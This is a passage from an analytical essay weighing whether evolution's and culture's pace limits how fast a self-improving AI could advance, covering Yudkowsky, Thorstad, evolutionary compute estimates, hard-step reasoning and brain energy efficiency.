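The paper illustrates evolution's lack of foresight with a simplified eye. Suppose an eye needs a retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, each with its own gene, and a fifth of the population carries each gene. Only one individual in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would be born with a complete eye. Selection therefore has to make the parts common in stages, whereas a designer can plan all five and add them at once.

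### A smaller claim than it seems

The conclusion removes only one reason for thinking that AI can't improve very fast, and doesn't predict that it will. The pace of cultural growth sets neither a minimum for a seed AI's early progress nor a maximum for its later progress. Yudkowsky called self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI".

On his account, the later pace depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. He compared this to dominoes, where the size of the first one matters less than how the rest are arranged. He wrote that we have "no idea" how capable an AI must be before it can keep improving without human help, or how fast it would progress after that. Evolution reached general intelligence without any intelligence to guide it, which he saw as a hint that the requirement might be low.

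The paper also makes a stronger claim. Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect AI to spend long in the human range, and did not think it plausible that AI would stay there. To stay, an AI would have to find every route to improvement blocked at exactly our level. This is a good argument against AI stopping at the human level, but not against a slow climb. If AI took fifty years to cross any range as wide as the human one, it would spend fifty years in ours even if nothing blocked it there. In 2002, nobody had observed strong self-improvement except in limited cases such as Eurisko, so there was no way to tell whether the crossing would take fifty years or fifty days.

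### Would a limit fall at the human level?

Yudkowsky also argues that a limit on all minds would be unlikely to fall exactly at the first species able to ask about it. As a rough illustration, suppose this limit is equally likely to fall in any of 100 bands of ability, starting with the human one. The chance that it falls in the human band is then 1%. The number of bands is made up, but the chance will be small for any limit that could fall over a wide range and has nothing to do with human ability.

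One possible objection is that the two levels are related. The physicist David Deutsch has argued that people are already universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that anyone can. The first general-purpose computers were universal in a similar sense, since they could run any program a later machine can, given enough time and memory. If the ability to ask about limits comes with that kind of universality, the first species to ask would also be at the top, and there would be no coincidence. But this ceiling would apply only to what minds can understand in principle. A modern computer is billions of times faster than those early machines, and a similar gap between minds would greatly affect the speed of research.

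Yudkowsky also noted that *Homo sapiens* is young compared with *Homo erectus*, so the record gives no reason to think that evolution has hit a hard limit. The Jebel Irhoud fossils weaken this argument slightly, because they show that brains were already about their modern size 300,000 years ago. But his paper argues that even if our species had been stuck for a long time, a limit on evolution working with neurons would be unlikely to apply to programmers working with transistors. Big brains need a lot of food and make childbirth difficult, and these constraints don't apply to data centres.

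His remark that "we have no evidence supporting such a bound" is weaker than it sounds, because in 2002 no machine was close enough to human ability for evidence of one to be likely. There is more evidence now. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list "no human ceiling" among the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety work. They see no fundamental obstacle that would limit AI to human ability under current methods. Programs that learned Go only by playing against themselves became better than any person, and they say the protein-structure program AlphaFold has an intuitive understanding of proteins far beyond any human's.

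These cases rule out a limit at the human level for those tasks, though not for general intelligence. Shah and colleagues add that AI systems no cleverer than people could still achieve things people can't, if there were enough of them and they ran fast enough. A limit on the ability of a single mind would therefore not set the limit on what AI could do.

### The one-sided inference about difficulty

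In 2013 Yudkowsky restated the comparison with nature in terms of difficulty curves. He thought the curve for human engineers should stay below the curve for natural selection, meaning that anything blind selection managed should be no harder for engineers with foresight. He didn't expect the same steps to be hard for both.

Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which engineers build easily but natural selection has hardly ever produced. He expected many cases like this, where selection gets stuck but a designer with foresight does not, and few of the reverse. He guessed that early AIs would get stuck less often than selection but more often than human engineers, and that advanced AIs would get stuck less often than human engineers.

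The inference works in only one direction. If selection took a step, we know roughly the most that the step can cost an engineer in effort. If selection was slow to take it, or never did, we learn very little, because the step may have been hard only for selection. Nature's record therefore caps the difficulty of building intelligence without capping the speed. It doesn't guarantee any particular speed either, since selection has a head start of hundreds of millions of years and engineers may have far less effort to spend. (How much search evolution actually needed is a separate and difficult question.)

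Enzymes are a difficult case for the claim that foresight always helps. Chemists could rarely predict which changes would improve an enzyme, so Frances Arnold's laboratory mutated the genes at random, tested the results and mutated the best variants again. Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The inference still holds, because engineers who can't do better than selection can copy it. But they then have to run all the trials, so the cap on difficulty is much less reassuring in practice.

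Yudkowsky tested the inference on a hypothetical schedule. Suppose engineers take 80 years to build an AI as intelligent as *Homo erectus*. Such an AI would probably be too limited to help much with its own development. Yudkowsky would still be astonished if the engineers needed another 90 years to reach *Homo sapiens*, because evolution took far longer to reach *Homo erectus* from scratch than to get from there to us.

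Brains have evolved for over 500 million years, and the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took about 1.7 million years, or 0.34% of that time. If engineering effort followed the same proportions, that last step would take 0.34% of 80 years, or about three months. For it to take 90 years, matching a year of late hominid evolution would have to require about 330 times as much engineering effort as matching an average earlier year.

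Part of that gap might be real, because hominids probably competed on intelligence much more than earlier animals did. Yudkowsky doubts that this competition could close the gap, because improvements that depend on one another still had to spread in order. He also points out that chimpanzees share most of our neural architecture, so a team that could build the shared part should not take decades over the rest.

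He accepts that the 90 years are logically possible, since engineers might find it vastly easier than selection did to reach *Homo erectus*, but only slightly easier to get from there to modern humans. But nothing we have observed suggests such a sharp change in relative difficulty, so he gives it a low probability. If he learned that it had happened, he would conclude that engineers had matched the performance of *Homo erectus* without building anything like one, using methods that didn't extend to what modern humans can do.

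The hominid example seems most likely to mislead because AI has not gained abilities in the order that hominids did. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but couldn't do anything that an ape can. Language models could write fluent essays before robots could reliably tidy a room. We can learn little about these systems from an argument about the distance between *Homo erectus* and *Homo sapiens*, because they were never at either point.

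### Limits set by the improver and by the problem

The 2002 argument's premise that evolution and culture are weak processes needs only a small correction. Sex made selection more effective, and reading made people better at learning, so each process sometimes improved its own ability to produce improvements. That makes them slightly better guides to AI than the argument implies, but neither could do what an AI with access to its own code might do.

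The claim that the pace of evolution and culture depended on their improvers is more doubtful, because pace also depends on the problem. Changing the improver removes a limit that comes from the improver, such as a generation time of 25 years, but any improver would still face the limits that come from the problem.

The fossil record alone may not show whether human evolution took so long because the task was large or because selection was slow. Suppose getting from early hominins to modern humans required 7,000 units of design work, and selection did a thousandth of a unit a year. That would take seven million years. It would take just as long if the job required seven million units and selection did one a year. Engineers who could do 100 units a year would finish in 70 years in the first case and 70,000 years in the second, yet the fossils would look the same in both. Actual estimates of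 how much information selection can add per generation differ by a factor of thousands.

Cases where different improvers have worked on the same problem, or where someone has proved a limit, are more informative. The wheel is a clear example of a limit set by the improver, and sorting is one of a limit set by the problem. Any method that sorts by comparing two items at a time needs at least about 18.5 million comparisons to guarantee putting a million items in order. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in 1945, never needs more than about 19 million, so no other comparison-based method can lower that maximum by more than about 3%.

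A program that sorts whole numbers can avoid even this limit by going through them digit by digit instead of comparing them with each other. A limit that seems to apply to a whole problem may apply only to one way of solving it. A better improver can sometimes find another way, although there may not be one.

Physical limits apply to both brains and computers, but they may allow speeds far beyond the brain's. At room temperature, an irreversible operation on one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so the brain's 20 watts could power up to 7 × 10²¹ of them a second. Yudkowsky guesses that the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses are each active about once a second. A brain that ran a million times faster on the same power could therefore still use about 70 bit operations for each synaptic event.

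An engineered improver might also be able to copy a good researcher, which we cannot do. In an online discussion of Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's *rebooting the singularity* (2025), Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini imagined a laboratory that could duplicate a talented employee called Ava. Each copy would be as good as the original, whereas a firm that keeps hiring has to accept weaker candidates. A commenter replied that a company made up only of Avas would have all of her blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. Both points seem right. A few copies would probably be nearly as useful as the same number of equally talented people hired separately, but a million would not, unless they could develop in different directions.

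### What Moore's law leaves out

A steady trend, such as the one in computer chips, can hide both how capable the improver is and how hard the problem is. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Around 2001, Yudkowsky asked the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph on which a $1,000 computer matched one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, all on the same trend. He wondered why the trend wouldn't change once there were minds with a billion times our computing power. Kurzweil answered that those minds were what would keep the trend going.

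Yudkowsky thought this was backwards, because the pace of chip progress ought to depend on the engineers, and faster engineers should speed it up. If the researchers ran on the chips they were improving, the first doubling might take 18 months, the next nine, and the next four and a half, and the total time would never exceed 36 months. He didn't trust the 36-month figure, but he did think progress would speed up, because it would be odd if chips became harder to design just as their designers became faster.

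Computer chips have become harder to design. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) cites an economic study which found that research productivity in semiconductors fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts still followed a nearly straight line on the graph because companies put vastly more people and money into research. The growth in both the research effort and the difficulty of the work was therefore not visible in the graph.

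Thorstad gives this as an example of good ideas becoming harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. He says the growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so AI researchers will face it too. He grants that AI could help with one cause, the growing amount that people must learn before they can contribute. Still, a small decline in productivity would become very large as it compounded over many rounds of self-improvement.

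But the improver's gains compound as well, so whether ideas get harder to find matters less than whether they do so faster than the researchers improve. If chips double every two years, an 18-fold fall in research productivity over 43 years makes each doubling about 14% harder than the last. In Yudkowsky's calculation, the first doubling takes two years, and all the doublings together take 48 months if each is as hard as the last. If each is 14% harder, they take about 56 months. Diminishing returns barely slow the process in this example, because the researchers' speed doubles each time the work becomes 14% harder. A steeper rise in difficulty could easily reverse this.

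The calculation also assumes that making chips involves nothing but thinking. Thorstad points out that speeding up nine-tenths of an algorithm's components can make it at most ten times faster if the other tenth can't change. If a tenth of each 18-month doubling consisted of building factories and waiting for materials, no doubling could take less than 1.8 months.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives an exact condition for a singularity, which is growth without limit in a finite time. A process that improves in rounds has a singularity only if its gains add up to infinity while the lengths of its rounds add up to a finite number. Very strong feedback isn't enough. If every round took a year, a quantity could go from 2 to 4, 16, 65,536 and then a number with almost 20,000 digits without reaching a singularity.

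A minimum doubling time of 1.8 months therefore rules out a singularity. But chips that doubled every 1.8 months would improve about 100-fold a year, faster than anything recorded in nature or in the history of computing. A limit set by the problem can prevent infinite growth and still allow improvement much faster than that of evolution and culture.

### Who has to prove what

Thorstad could accept all of this and still reject the singularity hypothesis, his term for the idea that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He objects that this is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that was improbable to begin with, so it needs many strong reasons in its favour. Until someone provides them, he thinks we should give it little credence, though he doesn't claim that it is physically impossible.

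He uses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how much growth such claims require. In it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18 months. With ordinary exponential growth, a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and still takes 20 years with a doubling every two years.

Fast growth also tends to end. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion.

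Thorstad also objects to arguments that rely on a single moment in history. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that increases in intelligence lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems, and gave Alan Turing as an example. The difference between Turing and an average person seems small, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. Thorstad makes two fair criticisms. The example shows the relationship between intelligence and design ability at only one early point, when the easy discoveries were still available, and Turing's advantage in design may have been much larger than any advantage in general intelligence.

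This objection doesn't weaken the claim that nature's pace sets no ceiling, because that claim doesn't predict any growth rate. It does show that people can't infer from the claim how fast AI could improve itself.

How heavy the burden of proof should be is debatable. Exponential growth over many orders of magnitude is unusual, but computing has already had it. By Thorstad's own figures, the number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million. He answers that computers plainly haven't become 33 million times more intelligent, and that exponential increases in computing power have typically produced linear gains on tasks such as chess and weather prediction. That is a good reason not to treat transistor counts as a measure of intelligence, but it makes his case depend more on specific evidence about the returns to computing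 power, which people can measure and dispute, and less on a general presumption against fast growth.

The choice of starting point also depends on how well you think past trends predict the future. The "outside view" forecasts a project from the record of similar ones. Yudkowsky challenges it with a warning by the economist Robert Lucas that past patterns may not hold once policy changes. In the United States, unemployment and inflation seemed to trade off regularly while the Federal Reserve was trying to moderate inflation. When it gave that up to reduce unemployment, people changed their expectations, so the pattern shifted. Yudkowsky thinks past growth curves are similar, since they all come from a world in which human brains did the research. If that changes, a long record of slower growth is less reassuring than its length suggests. The record also provides no estimate of the new speed,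 so Thorstad can still ask for one.

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to Thorstad and other critics by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has better arguments for it and faces less serious objections. They also defend the strong version, using evidence about machine learning progress and a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but still treats it as credible that self-improvement could change AI's abilities enough within a short time to matter for safety.

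Thorstad has heard this kind of reply before. In October 2025 he recorded an interview for the podcast Into AI Safety, *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, and its description lists among the topics why people "keep backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". That complaint is fair when someone defends the weak claim and then goes on using the strong one. But the weak claim may still be true, and Thorstad's main argument has less force against it. He writes that diminishing productivity may not greatly threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what we know. A few quick advances past the best human researchers could cause the problems that worry people.

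It also takes more evidence to justify believing that something will happen than to justify preparing for it. Suppose you give rapid self-improvement a 1% chance, then find evidence that is 20 times more likely to appear if it is coming than if it isn't. Your estimate should rise to about 17%. Thorstad would be right that the hypothesis remained unproven, but an AI company that made no plans for it would still be reckless.

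## How much search evolution needed, and whether engineers need as much

Evolution was slow, and it tested an enormous number of animals. If finding a design for human intelligence took that much searching, engineers may have to search a lot too, even if foresight shortens the work. This is probably the best reason to treat evolution's record as a warning that AI progress could be slow.

### Baum's search argument

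Baum, who doubted the distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, thought the hard part was crafting the mind's software, a problem he called NP-hard. NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through a list of cities, are at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Every known method for solving them exactly can take explosively longer as the problems get bigger. Baum thought solving the software problem took a huge amount of computation, with millions or billions of brains making small improvements and passing them on.

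Evolution can't have found the design by trying genomes at random. As Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Baum made this point himself, using a very rough estimate that 10³⁰ to 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. Even 10⁴⁰ random tries could find the right combination of only about 133 yes-or-no choices, and the human genome can encode about six billion.

Yudkowsky replied in 2006 that the history of life doesn't look like a search for the answer to an NP-hard problem. In such a search, failed attempts give no clue to where the solution is, so animals would have had no intelligence until evolution found the human brain by luck. If improvement were possible but got exponentially harder, each equal step in intelligence would have taken many times as many generations as the last. The fossil record shows no such slowdown. *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*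 took about 2.2 million years, and *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* about 1.7 million.

He also overstated his case when he said that improvements on NP-hard problems don't add up because fixing one part breaks another. If you start with any route through the cities and keep replacing two roads with two others whenever this shortens the route, you typically end up within about 5% of the best one. So small improvements can add up even when the best solution is out of reach. But this hurts Baum's argument more than Yudkowsky's, because even if we know a problem is NP-hard, we still know little about how much search a good solution needs.

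Yudkowsky accepted that *optimal* intelligence is NP-hard, and probably impossible to compute at all. He also credited Justin Corwin with pointing out that evolution may have been working on designs so poor that big gains were easy to find. Improvement could become much harder at higher levels of intelligence. Yudkowsky expected an AI to make an enormous leap before reaching that point, but we can't tell from the evolutionary record where it is.

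### Counting evolution's computation

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation evolution had used. The estimate was part of her "Biological Anchors" report, which tried to forecast when AI would transform the world. Cotra counted only the activity of nervous systems. Tiny animals vastly outnumber large ones, so she assumed that our average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, performing about 10⁴ FLOP per second. With about 10²¹ such animals alive at any time, for about a billion years (roughly 10¹⁶ seconds), the total is

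10⁴ × 10²¹ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

A billion years is closer to 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, but the difference hardly matters in such a rough estimate. Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives the figure as 10⁴⁵, which doesn't match these factors.

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate in 2012, based mainly on insects. They assumed 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years and asked what it would take to replay this in a single year. Their answer was 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. (The factors they list actually give a low end of about 10³⁴, which over a year comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ FLOP, close to Cotra's total.)

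Cotra meant her figure as a generous upper estimate. Shulman and Bostrom explain why engineers should need much less search. Much of evolution's search went into things like the arms race between immune systems and parasites. The same lethal mutations kept recurring, and animals in very dangerous environments died before they could benefit from learning. Engineers could select directly for reasoning, and could often test a design without simulating its whole life. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the search by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Reducing 10⁴¹ FLOP by 25 orders of magnitude leaves 10¹⁶, which a good graphics card can do in minutes, so we can learn very little from the estimate alone about how much search engineers need.

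The figure leaves out the computation needed to simulate an environment. Engineers rerunning evolution on computers would need one because, unlike evolution, they couldn't test their animals in the real world. Simulating an environment in full physical detail would be hopeless, but Shulman and Bostrom think a simpler world designed to reward reasoning would probably work better.

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue from 2021. He argued that the compute needed to build a general AI depends on how much its builders know about thinking, and that nobody knows the relationship between the two. He compared such estimates to noticing that the brain runs on 20 watts and concluding that AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. In his view, evolution and engineers use computation so differently that there is no reason to expect equal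 amounts to give equal results.

This is a good objection to predicting a date from 10⁴¹ FLOP. It is a weaker objection to using the figure as an upper limit, which assumes only that engineers could do at least as well as evolution with the same resources. Events since 2020 support his point about knowledge. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, better algorithms have made training about three times as efficient each year. Over five years, that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 240.

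### The largest training runs

OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that training compute has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have used about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and 2 × 10²⁶ in 2026.

For comparison, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates that one human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. A brain running at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would do that much in 30 years. At the same rate, 100,000 AI researchers who thought about nothing else for ten years would do about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which gives a rough idea of how much thinking they have contributed.

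| Process | Computation (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Training GPT-3 in 2020 | 10²³ |
| One human lifetime of learning | 10²⁴ |
| Largest training run of 2026, if the trend held | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 researchers thinking for ten years | 3 × 10²⁸ |
| Cotra's estimate for evolution | 10⁴¹ |

The 2026 run uses about 200 times as much computation as a person's learning, but evolution used about 500 trillion times as much as the run. Developers also run many experiments and smaller models, but even if these used a thousand times as much computation as the largest run, evolution's total would still be about 500 billion times higher.

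In February 2026, Alexander wrote that models trained this way were close to completing tasks that take a person a full day, and newer models have gone further. So engineers have produced a good deal of what we call intelligence with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation.

### Starting from human text

That comparison makes the engineers look more efficient than they were, because their models learned from human text. A language model learns arithmetic, grammar and a great deal of science from the writing of people who already had evolved brains and knowledge accumulated through culture.

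Even writing took a lot of computation. If people spent a second on each of ten trillion words, their brains did about 10²⁸ FLOP while writing, 50 times as much as the 2026 training run. This leaves out everything they had to learn first and the evolution of their brains.

One person's learning may therefore be a fairer comparison than evolution, and by that standard the models look inefficient. In *Brain Efficiency*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell estimated that an older person has taken in about 10 billion words, and that GPT-3 trained on about ten times as many. He expected a language model to need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a person to match human performance, partly because it has to learn what words mean without first seeing and handling the things they refer to.

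But human text doesn't contain the design of a brain. Researchers had to find a network layout and a training method that could learn from text, and they did this with far fewer resources than evolution had. Some systems also learn with very little human help. Cannell gives the example of EfficientZero, which reached human level on Atari video games after the equivalent of two hours of play, although it also evaluated a huge number of imagined moves. Because games provide a score, this is limited evidence about learning in general.

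Relying on human text doesn't prevent AI from reaching the human level, because the text already exists. It matters more beyond that level, where an AI has to come up with new ideas and find out which ones are right. This should be much quicker in programming, where a computer can often check the answer, than in medicine, where a trial can take years. AI has already gone beyond human knowledge in areas such as Go and protein structure. But rapid progress up to the human level is only weak evidence that progress beyond it will be equally rapid, since people had already done much of the searching.

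### Observers and hard steps

The estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP also assumes that evolution on Earth was fairly typical. Intelligence may almost never evolve, even on planets with life. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded there, because planets where it failed have no observers (an observer selection effect). If Earth is such a lucky planet, the search needed to produce intelligence includes evolution on all the failed planets too, and 10⁴¹ FLOP is far too low.

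Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all observers. Every evolved observer finds that intelligence evolved, so under this rule the fact is almost no evidence of how hard that was. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence is also evidence for theories with more observers like you. If you began by giving easy and hard evolution equal odds, you would then consider easy evolution about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. Many people are suspicious of reaching such a conclusion from almost no evidence. The same assumption also makes you certain that there are infinitely many observers like you, if you gave this any chance to begin with.

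Under the self-sampling assumption, we need evidence that the selection effect can't distort. One source is intelligence outside our line of descent, since our existence doesn't require any other clever animals. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems and use tools. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to get food out of a tube. The steps from a primitive nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore can't be extraordinarily hard, unless the hard part came before these lines split. Neurons, for example, had already evolved by then.

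The timing of events gives more evidence. Robin Hanson imagined people with an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we consider only the people who open all five in time. In one successful run, the times were about 0.005, 0.09, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. The two easiest locks took noticeably less time, but the times for the other three don't show which was hardest.

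This happens because a very hard lock is about equally likely to open in any minute of the hour, so among the few people who succeed, early and late successes are about equally common. Their times would look much the same whether the lock takes ten hours on average or a million years. So if an evolutionary step was very unlikely, the time it took is almost no evidence of how unlikely it was.

It does tell us something about how many such steps there were. A "hard step" is one that would take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. Hard steps should be spread fairly evenly over the time available, with a similar gap left at the end. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, which may stay habitable for about another 1.1 billion. With *n* hard steps, the chance of finishing this early, among planets that finish at all, is

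(4.5 / 5.6)ⁿ

This is about 22% for seven steps, about 1% for 20, and about 3 in 10 billion for 100. The selection effect could therefore hide a few huge strokes of luck, but not hundreds spread along the whole path to intelligence.

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing to argue that there probably was at least one. He saw no reason why the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the lifetime of a star. If it were much shorter, we would expect to have appeared earlier. So it is probably much longer, in which case most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

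Early steps are more likely than recent ones to have needed this kind of luck. Suppose there were seven hard steps and the last one led directly to us. The other six should be scattered over 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them fell in the last six million years is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that probably at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

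Yudkowsky went further in 2013, arguing that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short to plausibly contain a hard step. He thought the origin of life or of multicellular organisms was much more likely to be one. His reasoning works if the step became possible only once *Australopithecus* existed, because it would then have happened surprisingly quickly for a hard step. But if the same lucky change had been possible in animals for hundreds of millions of years, it could have been hard and still have happened recently.

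*Computation complexity of AGI design* describes one way this could work. Ordinary selection gradually improves an "easy" part of the mind, together with a crude version of a "hard" part. Then a much better version of the hard part appears by luck and replaces the crude one. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with no obvious sign of such an event, but a small change in wiring might not be visible.

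Even if a step was hard for evolution, engineers may not need to repeat it. Complex cells and multicellular life may each have taken evolution about a billion years, but Yudkowsky notes that engineers have had no comparable trouble making complex things out of complex parts. Neurons are more of a concern, because they might contain a trick that is very hard to find. The success of artificial neural networks, which use extremely simplified neurons, suggests that much of intelligence doesn't depend on such a trick. Engineers could also learn the trick by studying neurons, even if evolution found it by luck.

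### Is the brain close to its physical limits?

If evolution had made brains about as efficient as physics allows, computers could not become much more efficient than brains. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell argues that the brain is probably within a factor of about ten of the limits on energy efficiency for its size. Building a computer equal to the brain would then use up most of the possible hardware gains, leaving little room for a sudden jump afterwards. If the brain were a million times worse than the limits, computers could keep improving long after they matched it. In his 2021 dialogue, Yudkowsky put the shortfall at a factor of about half a million.

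They disagree mainly about what counts as a limit. In theory, erasing one bit at room temperature takes only about 0.02 electronvolts. Cannell says that a switch reliable enough to be useful needs about 1 electronvolt, and that sending signals along wires takes still more. He also treats the connections between neurons as analog devices, which do arithmetic with varying amounts of electric charge. On his figures, the more precise ones need about 6,000 electronvolts per multiplication.

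*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that physics doesn't require computation to use this much energy. A digital multiplication of similar precision could in theory take less than 0.32 electronvolts, and a computer could recover most of the energy it uses to make a bit reliable. Moving information doesn't require a minimum amount of energy either, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. In the comments on the post, Cannell agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation", meaning computers of the kind we know how to build. He doubted that the alternatives would be practical soon.

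Two physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed also doubted that the brain is near the theoretical limit. David Wolpert said that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit, and expected this to be very far from the limit (*A conversation with Professor David Wolpert*, 2020). Jess Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the limit (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel*, 2020). Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers could still be roughly right.

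But even if that claim is true, it limits only how much computation a machine gets from each unit of energy. A commenter on *Brain Efficiency* compared brains and AI to birds and planes, pointing out that something can be very efficient by one measure and inefficient by another. Brains have to run on food and fit inside a skull. Cannell estimates that a brain-like computer running a million times faster than a brain would need about 10 megawatts. That much power would make a brain-sized machine much hotter than the surface of the sun. A large data centre can easily supply 10 megawatts, although spreading the machine out would make its signals travel further and use more energy.

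Cannell's view also allows for very fast learning. He estimated that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, about 1,000 graphics chips could train a brain-sized model in a month or less, for about $1 million, whereas a person takes decades to learn as much. The chips would run about 1,000 copies of the model at once.

An efficient brain wouldn't rule out better software, either. *Brain Efficiency* doesn't directly address whether people's methods of reasoning and research are efficient, though Cannell later said he expects only limited gains there. Davidson and colleagues guess that better software could make AI training about 10¹³ times as efficient. Five of those 13 orders of magnitude come from assuming that a future model, GPT-6, would need 10²⁹ FLOP to do what a person learns to do with 10²⁴. With the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the trend gives for 2026, the same method would yield only about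 two orders of magnitude instead of five. Most of the other eight come from a rough judgement about how far training could improve on human learning, so the total is very uncertain.

Companies can also get more computation by making more chips, even if each chip is no more efficient. Cannell replies that this takes time. Training GPT-4 already used a noticeable share of the best chips sold by Nvidia, the leading designer, and he expected even a tenfold increase in production to be slow. That may well delay an AI's progress, but the delay would depend on how fast people can build factories and power stations, and hardly at all on how efficient the brain is.

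## Predictions drawn from the natural record

The natural record might give some idea of how fast AI will improve, even if the pace of evolution sets no limit on it. In 2013 Yudkowsky argued from the growth of hominid brains that a mind able to improve itself would probably either get stuck or improve very fast. Robin Hanson had earlier compared the growth rates of foraging, farming and industrial economies, and found that another jump of the same size would lead to an economy that doubles about every two weeks. Both used weakly self-improving processes to predict what might come after them.

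### Putting the mind in place of selection

Yudkowsky sees no clear slowdown in hominid evolution and infers that ability grew at least in proportion to the total selection behind it, on a "linear or moderately superlinear" curve.

He then supposes that better minds stay just as hard to build, but that the mind's own ability replaces selection as the source of improvements, so each gain brings the next one sooner. A mind too weak to find worthwhile improvements would get stuck without outside help, as he thought had happened to every AI by 2013, while a more capable one would take off. He calls this "bottleneck or breakthrough". A mind between these two could improve slowly and steadily, but he expects that range of ability to be narrow, and any mind in it to be heading for the breakthrough.

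In the growth model used earlier, this means estimating the difficulty curve, *d*, from hominid evolution and then switching from the weak process to the strong one. Steady gains under constant selection would imply a *d* of 0, and the self-improving mind would grow exponentially. Accelerating gains would imply a *d* below 0 and even faster growth. Even if *d* is 0, the fossils can't show whether an AI would take a week or a century to double its ability.

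The model also assumes that a mind's skill at improving minds rises in step with its general ability, and the natural record contains no evidence about this.

### Brain size and energy

Yudkowsky puts human brains at about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, though typical volumes of roughly 1,350 and 400 cubic centimetres give a ratio nearer 3.4. He thinks better algorithms explain most of the difference in ability. Organs can change size quickly under strong selection, so if a bigger *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, humans would probably have evolved much sooner. Hominids also didn't need brains a hundred times as large, which he takes as evidence against the idea that steady gains in intelligence always require exponentially more hardware.

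That evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows how many equal steps of intelligence separate us from *Australopithecus*. If there were two, and each required brain size to double, the total increase would also be fourfold.

Yudkowsky has a better argument from energy use. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same thinking with 19%. Selection will tend to move the spare 1% to wherever it most helps survival and reproduction, perhaps the immune system. If extra thinking brings little benefit, the brain should shrink, just as someone whose rooms are already bright enough will spend less on lighting after buying efficient bulbs. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms made extra brain tissue more valuable, so selection favored more of it. Economists call a similar effect the Jevons paradox, in which people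 use more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently.

Brains could also have grown because energy became easier to get. Hominids probably began to eat more meat and later cooked their food, which would have made a large brain easier to fuel even if the benefits of extra thinking were falling. So the growth shows that the benefits of bigger brains outweighed the drawbacks, but it is much weaker evidence of how those benefits changed.

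Yudkowsky agrees that the argument doesn't provide any numbers. He also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and concludes that selection for brain size can't have been strong in very recent evolution. The returns may have levelled off by then, at least as measured by surviving children. This is a problem for his argument, because an AI near human ability would start from the most recent part of the curve. But the number of surviving children is a poor measure of how well someone thinks. John von Neumann, for example, whom Yudkowsky usually cites as a case of extreme human ability, had only one child.

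### Rising selection pressure

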